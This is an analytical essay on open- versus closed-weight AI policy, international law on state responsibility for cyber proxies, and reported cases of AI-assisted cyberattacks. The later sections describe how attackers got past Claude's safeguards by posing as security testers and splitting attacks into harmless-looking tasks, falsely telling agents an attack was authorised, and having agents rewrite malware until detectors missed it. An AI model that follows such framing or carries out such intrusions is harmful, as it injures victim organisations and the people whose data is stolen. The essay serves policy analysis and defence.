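Advocates of openness also doubt that keeping models closed would stop the attackers who matter most from getting them. Governments can build their own, and even Seger and colleagues listed states among the few actors with enough computing power to train the most capable models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that also commented to NTIA, compared open-weight models to encryption, which criminals and ordinary businesses also use. It argued that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without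 reducing the risk.

Keeping models closed would make some defensive work harder. *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, explains that companies can use an open-weight model to study sensitive security data without sending it to an outside firm. Defenders who test their systems by imitating attackers also need lawful access to the models that attackers use. But NTIA also noted that many developers do their best defensive research in-house. This limits how much defensive research depends on published weights.

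Closed models also let a developer or its government cut users off. OpenAI could shut out a hospital or a foreign ministry the same way it shut out hackers, and the US government might order it to. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may be used for, whereas people who hold a model's weights can set their own rules. Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. AEI, a Washington think tank, expects open systems to be the main way that people in the Global South get access to AI.

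*Geopolitical Considerations*, another chapter of the NTIA report, includes the argument that if those countries cannot get open models from democracies, they may get them from China. NTIA thought that developing countries with access to American open models might use those of "countries of concern" less, and that wide use of American models would help the United States shape international norms. It also warned that rival states could build on American models instead of paying to train their own, and so avoid some of the effect of US limits on chip exports.

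A year later, the Trump administration made encouraging open-source and open-weight AI one of the aims of *America's AI Action Plan*. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration expected that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and concluded that they have "geostrategic value". The plan let developers choose how to release their models and offered indirect help, such as easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and an NTIA effort to get smaller businesses to use open models. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, called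 the support for open models a surprise and a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert welcomed the plan in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He wants Americans to build open models that can compete with China's, an effort called the American DeepSeek Project after the Chinese developer. He wrote that start-ups that adapt open models mostly use Alibaba's Qwen, although larger companies hesitate to adopt Chinese models. He attributed the shortage of American alternatives to how little companies earn from publishing weights. If he is right, permitting open release may not lead many companies to do it.

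The argument about rivals is stronger on trade and political influence than on attacks. Once weights are public, Washington has no more control over copies of an American model than over copies of a Chinese one, and a gang in Moscow can run either. The developer's home state can influence a model only before publication, for instance by requiring tests for dangerous abilities or by affecting what the model tells users about politics. The Action Plan ordered checks of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points because of this political influence.

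### Why both sides cite the state-backed attacker

Supporters of closed models argue that government-backed attackers are the best reason for developers to keep control of their models, because police in the attackers' home country won't intervene. Supporters of open release argue that such control is futile, because a government can supply its proxies with its own model.

OpenAI and NTIA drew opposite conclusions from the same state-linked hackers. OpenAI cited the groups it had caught as proof that closed models let a developer intervene. NTIA repeated the account in its report but pointed out that these groups had used closed models even though open ones were available. It suggested that adversaries might continue to do so, in which case a ban on publishing model weights would not affect them.

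NTIA's observation can also support OpenAI's case. If the hackers knowingly chose a model whose developer could watch them over one that nobody could watch, they presumably thought the watched model was much better, and losing access to it would have set them back. But they may not have thought about being watched, or an open model may have been nearly as good. Their behavior after OpenAI cut them off could help settle this, but neither OpenAI nor NTIA reported it.

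The answer probably also depends on how closely the state is involved. A contractor working under the orders of an intelligence service might receive a model that state engineers have trained or adapted. A ransomware gang that officials ignore gets no such help and has to use whatever it can download, buy or steal. Closing Western models would therefore hinder the gang more than the contractor, unless another developer publishes an equally capable model.

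### Tiered and staged release

Several writers propose that developers decide how widely to share each model based on how dangerous it proves in testing, instead of treating open and closed as the only options. In a tiered system, different groups of users get different kinds of access. In a staged system, access widens over time as the developer watches for misuse. The table combines the proposals of Özcan and colleagues with those of Seger and colleagues.

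| Form of access | Who gets it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone | Risk assessment, including tests of deliberately modified copies, puts the model below the danger threshold |
| Verified download | Researchers whose credentials and security the developer has checked | The model exceeds the threshold but offers clear scientific benefit |
| Sandbox | Researchers who work with the model on a protected system | Their research does not require them to hold the weights |
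| Staged access through the developer's servers | The public, starting with weaker versions | The developer needs few new safeguards before each wider release |
| No release | Nobody outside the developer | No other form of access makes the model safe enough |

If a developer using staged access has to add many safeguards between one stage and the next, Seger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that open release would lead to misuse, because attackers could strip those safeguards from a published copy. OpenAI used a simple form of staging in 2019, when it published a small version of its text generator GPT-2 and watched for abuses such as phishing emails. It saw no significant misuse and then published the full model.

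Özcan and colleagues model verified downloads on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers who meet security standards. They do not specify the danger thresholds themselves and want government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, to lead in setting them. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

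OpenAI came close to the test in the top row with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that the company deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and published it. They call this standard a moving target because every release changes the set of existing models, and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

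Access tiers do little if only one developer applies them. A developer willing to wait may lose customers to rivals who release sooner, so Seger and colleagues think regulation may have to bind the whole industry. Running a vetting system also costs money, and someone has to decide fairly who gets access.

Any access tier that includes the weights also risks leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week anyone could download the weights. Vetting is harder still when attackers have state backing, because an approved researcher in a permissive host state might have no safe way to refuse if the security services asked for a copy.

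After reading 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on access in 2024 or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance what to do when a model crosses it. Restrictions would follow only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet effectively monitor or respond to many of these risks. It also acknowledged that its approach might be too slow, because proof that a model is dangerous might come only after the model is released.

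### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is factual, beginning with how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. Seger and colleagues expected the danger to grow as models became more capable, but did not predict how risky the next generation would be. NTIA said the marginal risk of cyberattacks from open models was unclear and thought it would vary with the type of attack and the attackers' existing skills. It expected the largest near-term effect in phishing and other deception. Even a large benefit to attackers would not settle the dispute, because the same model might help defenders just as much.

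Closing a model also might not stop attackers. They may steal someone else's account, trick the model into helping, or use a somewhat worse open-weight model. The developer also has to recognise misuse, which Kapoor and colleagues note is difficult in the search for software flaws because security staff and criminals make much the same requests. When blocking requests, the developer therefore risks letting attackers through or taking a tool away from defenders.

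The third disagreement is over whether restrictions in one country can work when developers in another release their models openly. NTIA thought that unless other countries able to build such models also restricted them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, and that investment and talent might move abroad. DeepSeek and Alibaba have mostly published their models' weights, although Özcan and colleagues report doubts about whether the Chinese government will always allow it.

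These uncertainties compound. Suppose publishing a model would add 100 successful attacks a year, and keeping it closed would stop half of them. Closure would prevent 50 attacks a year until someone abroad published an equally capable model. If that took six months, closure would prevent 25 attacks in total. If AI added almost no attacks, or if nearly every attacker could get around the closure, it would prevent almost none, however long the delay.

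Supporters of closed models can accept that closure only delays the spread of AI abilities. OpenAI told NTIA that the most advanced abilities of the time would eventually spread widely, and proposed using the delay to prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure could get early access to a new model and use it to strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. Security researchers already do something like this when they keep a software flaw secret until its maker has had time to fix it. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between the leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it. Closure can achieve more when this runway is longer, provided that hospitals, banks and power companies use the time to repair their systems.

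## The case for holding governments responsible, and their replies

Police can arrest a gang's members whichever AI model the gang uses. Some writers therefore think governments matter more than developers, and that victims should concentrate on making the states that tolerate attackers act against them. Hakmeh and colleagues take roughly this view of Russia's proxies. They point out that the international rules on proxies date from wars fought with guns and tanks, which few besides states could supply, whereas attackers can now buy cyber tools cheaply without any government's help. Agreeing on new rules could take years, so they would rather hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting attackers.

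The legal basis for blaming a host state affects what its victims may do in reply. Any government may respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or lodging protests. If the host state has broken international law, the victim may also take countermeasures. These are normally illegal acts, such as disabling servers in the host state, meant to make that state stop its violation or repair the damage. They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. If the host state has broken no rule, taking countermeasures against it is illegal.

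### When an attack counts as the state's own

Lawyers usually start from a set of articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but many reflect customary law, which binds states even without one. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes omissions, so a state that has a duty to act can break the law by doing nothing.

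To hold Russia legally responsible for an attack, a government has to show that the attackers had a particular relationship with the Russian state. This legal attribution differs from technical attribution, in which investigators trace an attack through malware and servers, and from political attribution, in which a government publicly names a culprit and can rely on secret intelligence to do so.

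Governments are easiest to hold responsible when the attackers are the state's own hackers. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's conduct, and Article 7 does so even when officials exceed their orders. Article 5 also covers private bodies that national law empowers to exercise government authority. Few proxies qualify, since a government that wants deniability is unlikely to pass a law authorising them.

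For most proxies, a victim has to rely on Article 8 or Article 11. Article 8 covers acts that people carry out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, and praise alone is not enough. In 2017 President Putin discussed the theoretical possibility that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections. Hakmeh and colleagues think Article 11 might have applied if he had unequivocally endorsed the hacking as part of a Russian state effort. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state to break the law, but doesn't cover help to a gang.

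Most disputes about proxies concern what "control" means in Article 8. The leading case involved the contras, rebels whom the United States backed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, found that American authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one contra force. The ICJ (1986) held that this help, even if it included choosing targets and planning the whole operation, did not make the contras' alleged killings and kidnappings American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, so a state can be responsible for helping attackers even when it is not responsible for what they do.

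In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar for deciding when a foreign state controls forces fighting inside another country. They required only "overall control", meaning that the state helps to organise, coordinate or plan a group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. The state does not have to choose the targets or order each operation. The judges' reasoning appears in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest from the body that took over the tribunal's work.

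*Tadić* may not help much against hackers, because the judges reserved its test for organised groups with a chain of command, such as militias. For individuals and groups without military organisation, they required the state to have given specific instructions for the act or publicly approved it afterwards. Some ransomware gangs have managers and a payroll, but a court might not consider them similar enough to a militia.

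The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was trying individuals under the laws of war, whereas the ICJ had been deciding whether a state was responsible. The ICJ kept to its own approach in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the court read Article 8 in line with its *Nicaragua* judgment and found that Belgrade did not automatically make some Bosnian Serb officers organs of its state by paying their salaries. In a dissenting opinion published by the ICJ (2007), a judge argued that overall control is the better test when a state and a group share a criminal purpose.

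Either kind of control is easier to prove when a group depends on its sponsor. The contras relied on American supply planes, and the ICJ considered that the power to withdraw such aid gave the United States potential control over them. A gang that can download a capable AI model needs less from the state, so a victim will find control harder to prove.

### The duty not to harbour attackers

Victims can avoid this problem by relying on an older case in which the court never established who had carried out the attack. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the ICJ found this unproven. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) recounts that the judges still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because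 it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. They based this partly on every state's duty, which lawyers call due diligence, not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

The court's reasoning about what Albania knew could also apply to cyberattacks. Albania's control of its territory did not automatically make it responsible or shift the burden of proof to it. But a victim can rarely gather evidence inside another state's borders, so the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence and gave special weight to linked facts that led to a single conclusion. Albania watched its waters closely and had protested about the British fleet's passage but not about the mines. A normal lookout on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines.

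Hackers are much harder to see than minelayers, and a gang running a downloaded model need not send requests to the model's developer. A victim would have to infer what the host state knew from other facts, such as unanswered requests for help or a published wanted notice like the German one for Oleg Nefedov. Malware that does not attack the host state's computers is weaker evidence of what officials know.

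In a 2015 report, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 non-binding norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under norm (c), states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The report also says states must not use proxies for such acts and should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not commit them from their territory.

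Governments disagree about whether norm (c) reflects a binding rule. According to Hakmeh and colleagues, most states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace think it does, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that due diligence is customary law. Several governments that accuse Russia of harbouring hackers therefore reject the rule that best fits their accusation. They may be wary because a binding duty would also apply to them, for instance if foreign hackers rented servers on their territory. Some states also prefer unclear rules because they want to be free to run their own cyber operations.

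Even if the duty is binding, governments and lawyers disagree about whether it applies only when a state knows of an attack or also when it should have known. They also disagree about whether a state must take precautions or only act once an attack is under way. They generally accept that a government does not breach the duty if it makes a reasonable attempt with the means it has but fails.

### Three test cases

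Suppose attackers use AI to break into a foreign power company and cut off electricity, which would be illegal if a state did it. In the first case, an intelligence service gives a gang a list of targets and a model adapted for hacking. In the second, a gang finds its own model, and officials knowingly leave the gang alone. In the third, a company publishes an open-weight model in a country with light regulation, and foreigners use it to carry out the attack from somewhere else.

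| Rule | Supplied gang: is the host state responsible? | Tolerated gang: is the host state responsible? | Foreign downloaders: is the developer's home state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Yes if it ordered the attack, doubtful if it only suggested targets | No | No |
| Later adoption (Article 11) | Only if it adopts the attack as its own | Only if it adopts the attack as its own | Only if it adopts the attack as its own |
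| Aid to another state (Article 16) | No, because a gang is not a state | No, because a gang is not a state | No, unless it knowingly helped a state behind the attack |
| Due diligence | Yes, if the duty binds | Yes, if the duty binds | Probably not |

Under *Nicaragua*, whether the supplied gang's attack counts as the state's is a close question. Choosing targets and supplying equipment were not enough in 1986, and a model is a kind of equipment. If an officer told the gang to attack a particular company, the gang acted on the state's instructions and the attack counts as the state's. If the officer handed over a list of targets and left the gang to decide, the attack may legally be the gang's alone, although the state could still be responsible for supplying the model. A service that kept the model on its own servers could also watch and stop each operation, which would be better evidence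 of effective control than giving the gang a copy.

An AI agent may also do more than anyone ordered. Suppose the officer ordered the attack on the power company, and the gang's agent then spread to a hospital. Article 7 holds a state responsible when its officials exceed their orders, but its text covers only state organs and bodies with governmental authority, not outsiders who fall under Article 8. The state would be responsible for the power cut, but its responsibility for the hospital would be doubtful.

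Article 8 does not cover the tolerated gang, because a state does not become responsible for an attack by ignoring it or gently encouraging it from a distance. The victim has to rely on due diligence, which forbids such tolerance if that duty is binding, and must still prove that officials knew. Its claim is strong if it sent the host state names and evidence and a capable police force did nothing, but weak if it can show only that officials had heard rumours. France and Switzerland have said that a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures. Britain would find it hard to justify them that way while denying that the duty is customary law. Where the duty is binding, a breach can be serious. The court held Albania responsible for the damage and deaths caused by the mines because it had stayed silent about them, even though, as far as the court could tell, it had not laid them.

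The claim against the developer's home state is the weakest. The developer is not a state organ and follows no government's instructions. Letting it publish a general-purpose model is hardly aid to a particular attack, and the duty of due diligence is hard to apply because the attackers and their computers are in another country. The result could be different if the government had arranged for the developer to supply a foreign intelligence service and knew what that service planned.

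A closed model might expose its developer's home state to a stronger claim than an open model would. When a gang in Moscow uses a closed model, its requests may run on servers in that state. If the government there knew of the attacks and ignored them, a victim could argue that it had let the gang use its territory. This argument is untested, and a government does not automatically know what its companies know. If the argument succeeded, a government would have a heavier duty when the developer could still cut attackers off than when the developer had given up that power.

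### Why disinformation is harder to bring under the law

Propaganda does less obvious damage than a power cut, and it may break no international rule even when a victim can prove which state directed it. The most relevant rule is the ban on intervention in other states' affairs. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that intervention is wrongful when it uses coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system and foreign policy. A false news story may not count as coercion, because it is meant to persuade, and people who believe it can still vote as they wish.

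Some operations come closer to coercion. Several governments argue that interfering with election systems to manipulate the vote could break the rule. Hakmeh and colleagues think a large disinformation campaign could also break it in certain circumstances, for example by discouraging vaccination during a pandemic. A fake notice with the wrong polling date is arguably worse in law than a slanderous article about a candidate, because it can stop people voting. It is less clear that AI turns persuasion into coercion by producing more of it. Readers faced with a thousand fake news sites can still decide for themselves, unless the sites crowd out information they need in order to act.

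Due diligence does not close this gap, because *Corfu Channel* and norm (c) concern only acts that are wrongful towards other states. They do not require a host state to stop propaganda that is not wrongful. For example, even if a court agreed with Anthropic that a state directed the Wagner-linked operation in Bangui, the operation's radio scripts would probably not count as coercion.

### How accused governments can reply

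Russia denies responsibility for cyberattacks from its territory, and China's embassy in Washington dismissed the i-Soon charges as a smear. Governments that deny responsibility can also demand proof, and the law partly supports them. The ICJ would not accept that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia without a high degree of certainty, and in the Srebrenica case it required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and of the state's responsibility for it. Accusing governments often cannot meet a high standard without exposing their intelligence sources. Hakmeh and colleagues report that governments have publicly blamed others for many cyber operations, but none has explicitly tied such an accusation to a breach of international law.

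A demand for proof is less convincing when it comes from a government that controls access to the evidence, which is why the *Corfu Channel* judgment gives victims more room to rely on inference. Accused states can also avoid a ruling by refusing to accept an international court's jurisdiction, as they are likely to do, and no state has yet brought a cyber dispute before one. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that described North Korean hacking in detail.

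Accused governments can also point to hackers on the other side. Ukraine's digital ministry organised the volunteer IT Army, and a pro-Ukrainian group called OneFist claimed in 2024 to have disrupted Russian power plants. In June 2022 Predatory Sparrow, a group that appears to favour Israel, attacked industrial equipment at three Iranian steelmakers. It claims to be independent, and nobody has confirmed that a state was involved. Derbyshire and colleagues apply the same scale to Predatory Sparrow as to pro-Russian and anti-Israeli groups, and suggest that Israel would be responsible if it were influencing, supporting or controlling the group.

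These examples test whether accusers apply their standards consistently, but they do not excuse Russia or Iran, since one state's wrongdoing does not make another's lawful. Ukraine came closer to giving instructions by posting targets for volunteers than Russia's state media did by promoting KillNet. Ukraine can answer that it is defending itself against an invasion, but it must still demand that its volunteers respect the laws of war, which protect hospitals and other civilian objects. Russia has the same duty towards its own hackers. In 2023 both KillNet and the IT Army told the BBC that they accepted rules for civilian hackers drawn up by advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, though other groups have not agreed to them.

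Poorer states can reply that they lack the investigators to stop attacks. This is a good defence where it is true, because due diligence depends on a state's capacity. But even a poor state can usually make hacking a crime and give other governments someone to contact. The UN's new permanent forum on information security, which began work in March 2026, will make capacity-building a priority. The defence weakens if a government turns down help, and Russia can hardly use it after arresting nearly 100 people in the Cryptex case. A rule holding governments responsible for attacks they should have known about would be harder on poor states if it covered downloaded models, because finding those on private computers would require extensive surveillance.

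A developer's home state can instead reply that light regulation of its AI industry is a lawful economic choice. The *Nicaragua* judgment lends this some support, since it lists the choice of an economic system among the matters that states may decide freely. A rival that coerced China or the United States into restricting open-weight models might itself be intervening unlawfully. Neither the 2001 articles nor norm (c) specifically requires a government to have models tested before their developers publish them.

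Critics of light regulation could draw on environmental law, which limits the harm that a state may let activities on its territory do to its neighbours, and argue that letting a company publish a dangerous model is like letting a factory poison a shared river. But unlike the factory, a model does harm only when someone decides to misuse it, and a victim would also have to show how much harm the release had added. For now, the home state's reply is legally sound. Other governments have little basis for accusing it of a breach, though they can still bargain with it over its policy.

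### Proposals for AI-run operations

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) propose treaty text for systems that select targets within limits set by a state and act without a human approving each attack. In their view, such autonomy does not change attribution. Article 4 applies if a military unit deploys the system, whether a person or a program made the last decision. If a proxy deploys it, the victim must still meet the *Nicaragua* test.

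Their text would make a state responsible for harm that its system caused within the authorised limits, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility only by showing that the system had acted outside its programmed limits and had also been under enough human control when the state deployed it. They measure human control with a score from 0 to 1:

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

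The letters stand for how well the state understands the system (U), can predict its actions (P) and can override it (O), whether it has time to intervene (T), and whether it can audit the results (A). With these weights, the required score is

MHC* = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. If R is 15 and the target is certainly civilian, such as a hospital, the required score is 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.98. Nayak and colleagues give 0.66 to Volt Typhoon, a campaign that kept access to American critical infrastructure for at least five years, and 0.44 to Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme discovered in 2010. The weights and the value of R are illustrative, and no court has adopted them.

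The proposals would also require a panel that includes an independent AI expert to review each system, and a legislature to approve any system that might attack civilian-type targets. For operations by state hackers, the main changes would be these checks and a requirement that a state claiming the exemption prove it had kept control. The exemption might even weaken existing law, since Articles 4 and 7 already hold a state responsible when its organs exceed their orders, however carefully it supervised them. The proposals would do little about proxies, because a state that leaves a gang alone has not authorised the gang's software.

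Measures against harbouring would reach more of these cases. Hakmeh and colleagues suggest learning from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. It can list a country without proving that the government ordered any particular crime. A similar list for cyberattacks could name host states that repeatedly ignored requests for help. Developers of closed models could supply some of the evidence by telling the host state about attackers they catch. The state could then no longer claim ignorance. Developers of open-weight models could rarely do this, because they cannot see who is using their models.

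## How much AI adds to cyberattacks by non-state actors

Most of what outsiders know about AI in cyberattacks comes from the developers whose models the attackers used and from security firms that investigated the break-ins. Their reports describe what attackers did with AI but rarely what they would have achieved without it.

It helps to divide the harm into three parts. The expected harm from a group of attackers is roughly

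H = N × p × L

where N is the number of targets they attack, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L is the average damage when it does. AI could raise any of the three. If it doubles N but the extra attacks are so careless that p falls by half, it has added nothing. There is good evidence that AI raises N, mixed evidence about p, and very little about L.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

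People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People decided when to move from scouting targets to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

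If staff time were the only limit on how many targets a team could attack, a team that did 10 to 20 percent of the work itself could attack five to ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller. Hackers already used ordinary programs to scan networks and crack passwords, so some of the automated work did not need AI. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

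Outside security researchers were sceptical of the report, objecting that Anthropic had published no server addresses or other technical traces they could use to check its account, and that the hackers had used familiar tools that defenders could already detect. Anthropic agrees that the tools were mostly ordinary open-source software, but it considers this worrying because other groups can get them too. The attribution to China also depends largely on Anthropic's own account. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques, describes the attackers more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

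### State hackers and their suppliers

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which includes technical traces for several cases, describes a Russian-speaking operator in a group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic found the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They took email from at least eight and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

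GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. Defenders could once slow a group down by publishing a way to recognise its tools, but Anthropic argues that attackers may now rebuild those tools faster than defenders can respond. People still made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows. Because an intelligence service already employs people who can write malware, this case is better evidence that AI saves skilled hackers time than that it makes unskilled hackers dangerous.

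TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a reprint of an August 2026 Bloomberg story. The firm obtained scripts and logs showing how the hackers used DeepSeek's model. One group had it write code to exploit software flaws, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains.

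The account gives no starting number or period for the doubling. It also counts attacks rather than successes, so it is evidence only about N. The groups may also have grown for other reasons, such as larger budgets. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a much flatter trend from Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, a rise of about 10 percent. Both figures may be right, because the bureau counted every attempt on those networks, while TeamT5 followed particular groups over an unstated period.

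Contractors use AI as well. Researchers found a public shared drive holding thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up with about ten employees. The company sold hacking software for roughly $44,500 to $74,000 to at least four hacking groups. One customer's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. According to the security firm CyCraft, the start-up used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. After copying an employee's Signal messages from a compromised computer, the hackers asked the chatbot to help build software to decrypt them, but they carried out the rest of the attack themselves.

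Some contractors had automated much of their work before they had AI agents. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains used by QTFY, a contractor group active since 2018. Lee reports that the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese armed forces. QTFY had built a system that spread scanning for weak targets across many computers. An AI agent that does the same scanning helps such a contractor less than it helps someone starting with nothing.

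### Attackers with no known sponsor

AI ought to make the most difference to people who work without a team. For example, in a case Anthropic calls GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 political and related organisations. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw on at least four websites and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. The activist then used stolen data to build a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

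Anthropic thinks a campaign of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is the judgement of experienced investigators, not a measurement, and a capable hacker working alone could have broken into some of these sites without AI. The activist's success rate of one in three was higher than GTG-1002's, which got into only a handful of its 30 targets, most likely because political parties and small media outlets are easier to break into than large technology companies.

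So far, AI has mainly helped criminals work faster. Anthropic caught several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate breached a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so these cases show AI speeding up crimes the group already committed.

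AI also makes it easy to repeat an attack that has worked once. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, switched from targeting hotel-booking platforms to targeting AI companies. The criminal attacked about thirty of them in four days, slightly adapting one successful approach for each, but failed in every attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model, which was the aim.

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similarly fast attack, in which the attackers planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes it to a financially motivated attacker who compromised thousands of credentials, while SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names a criminal group, TeamPCP. Google's researchers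 concluded that AI lets such attackers work at a scale usually associated with larger, better-funded groups. But SecurityBrief Asia notes that they described an incremental shift, not a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used AI for a more specialised job: searching for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. Its AI agents kept working while their owners were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Attackers can exploit a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about even if the victim has installed every update, so this kind of research could raise p as well as N.

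Anthropic reports ties to China's security industry for only one of the two students, a former intern at a security company. It says the group's hands-on intrusions were all inside China, but this is hard to reconcile with the group's retrieval of citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The agents may have retrieved those records with little human help, but Anthropic does not explain.

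In another case, the same person attacked both with and without an autonomous agent. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who connected DeepSeek's model to a freely available agent program. In a session in May 2026, the agent chose a software flaw, found 84 systems that might have it, and failed to break into any. It then surveyed ten families of products, picked a more promising flaw, and sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running the affected software. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form open to the public, and theirs required a login. A scan of more than 50 other systems also found no way in.

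Meanwhile, the hacker attacked other systems by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems belonging to others. The comparison is imperfect because the flaws and targets differed. The agent greatly increased the number of systems the hacker could examine, but it broke into none of them. Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure because systems with weaker settings would have been exposed. It estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. When asked to share some files, the agent put the hacker's whole working directory on the open internet, a mistake that a careful person might have avoided. This is how Unit 42 came to see the directory.

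### Intrusions into government systems

In August 2026 the Israeli company Dream described what it called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Someone had told the model that the attack was an authorised test.

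Dream would not name the victim. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that a source told the Financial Times it was Taiwan, and that the stolen data was in the traditional Chinese script used there. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident. The ministry did not say who was responsible. The article's headline uses "fully autonomous", but Dream's term was "near-autonomous".

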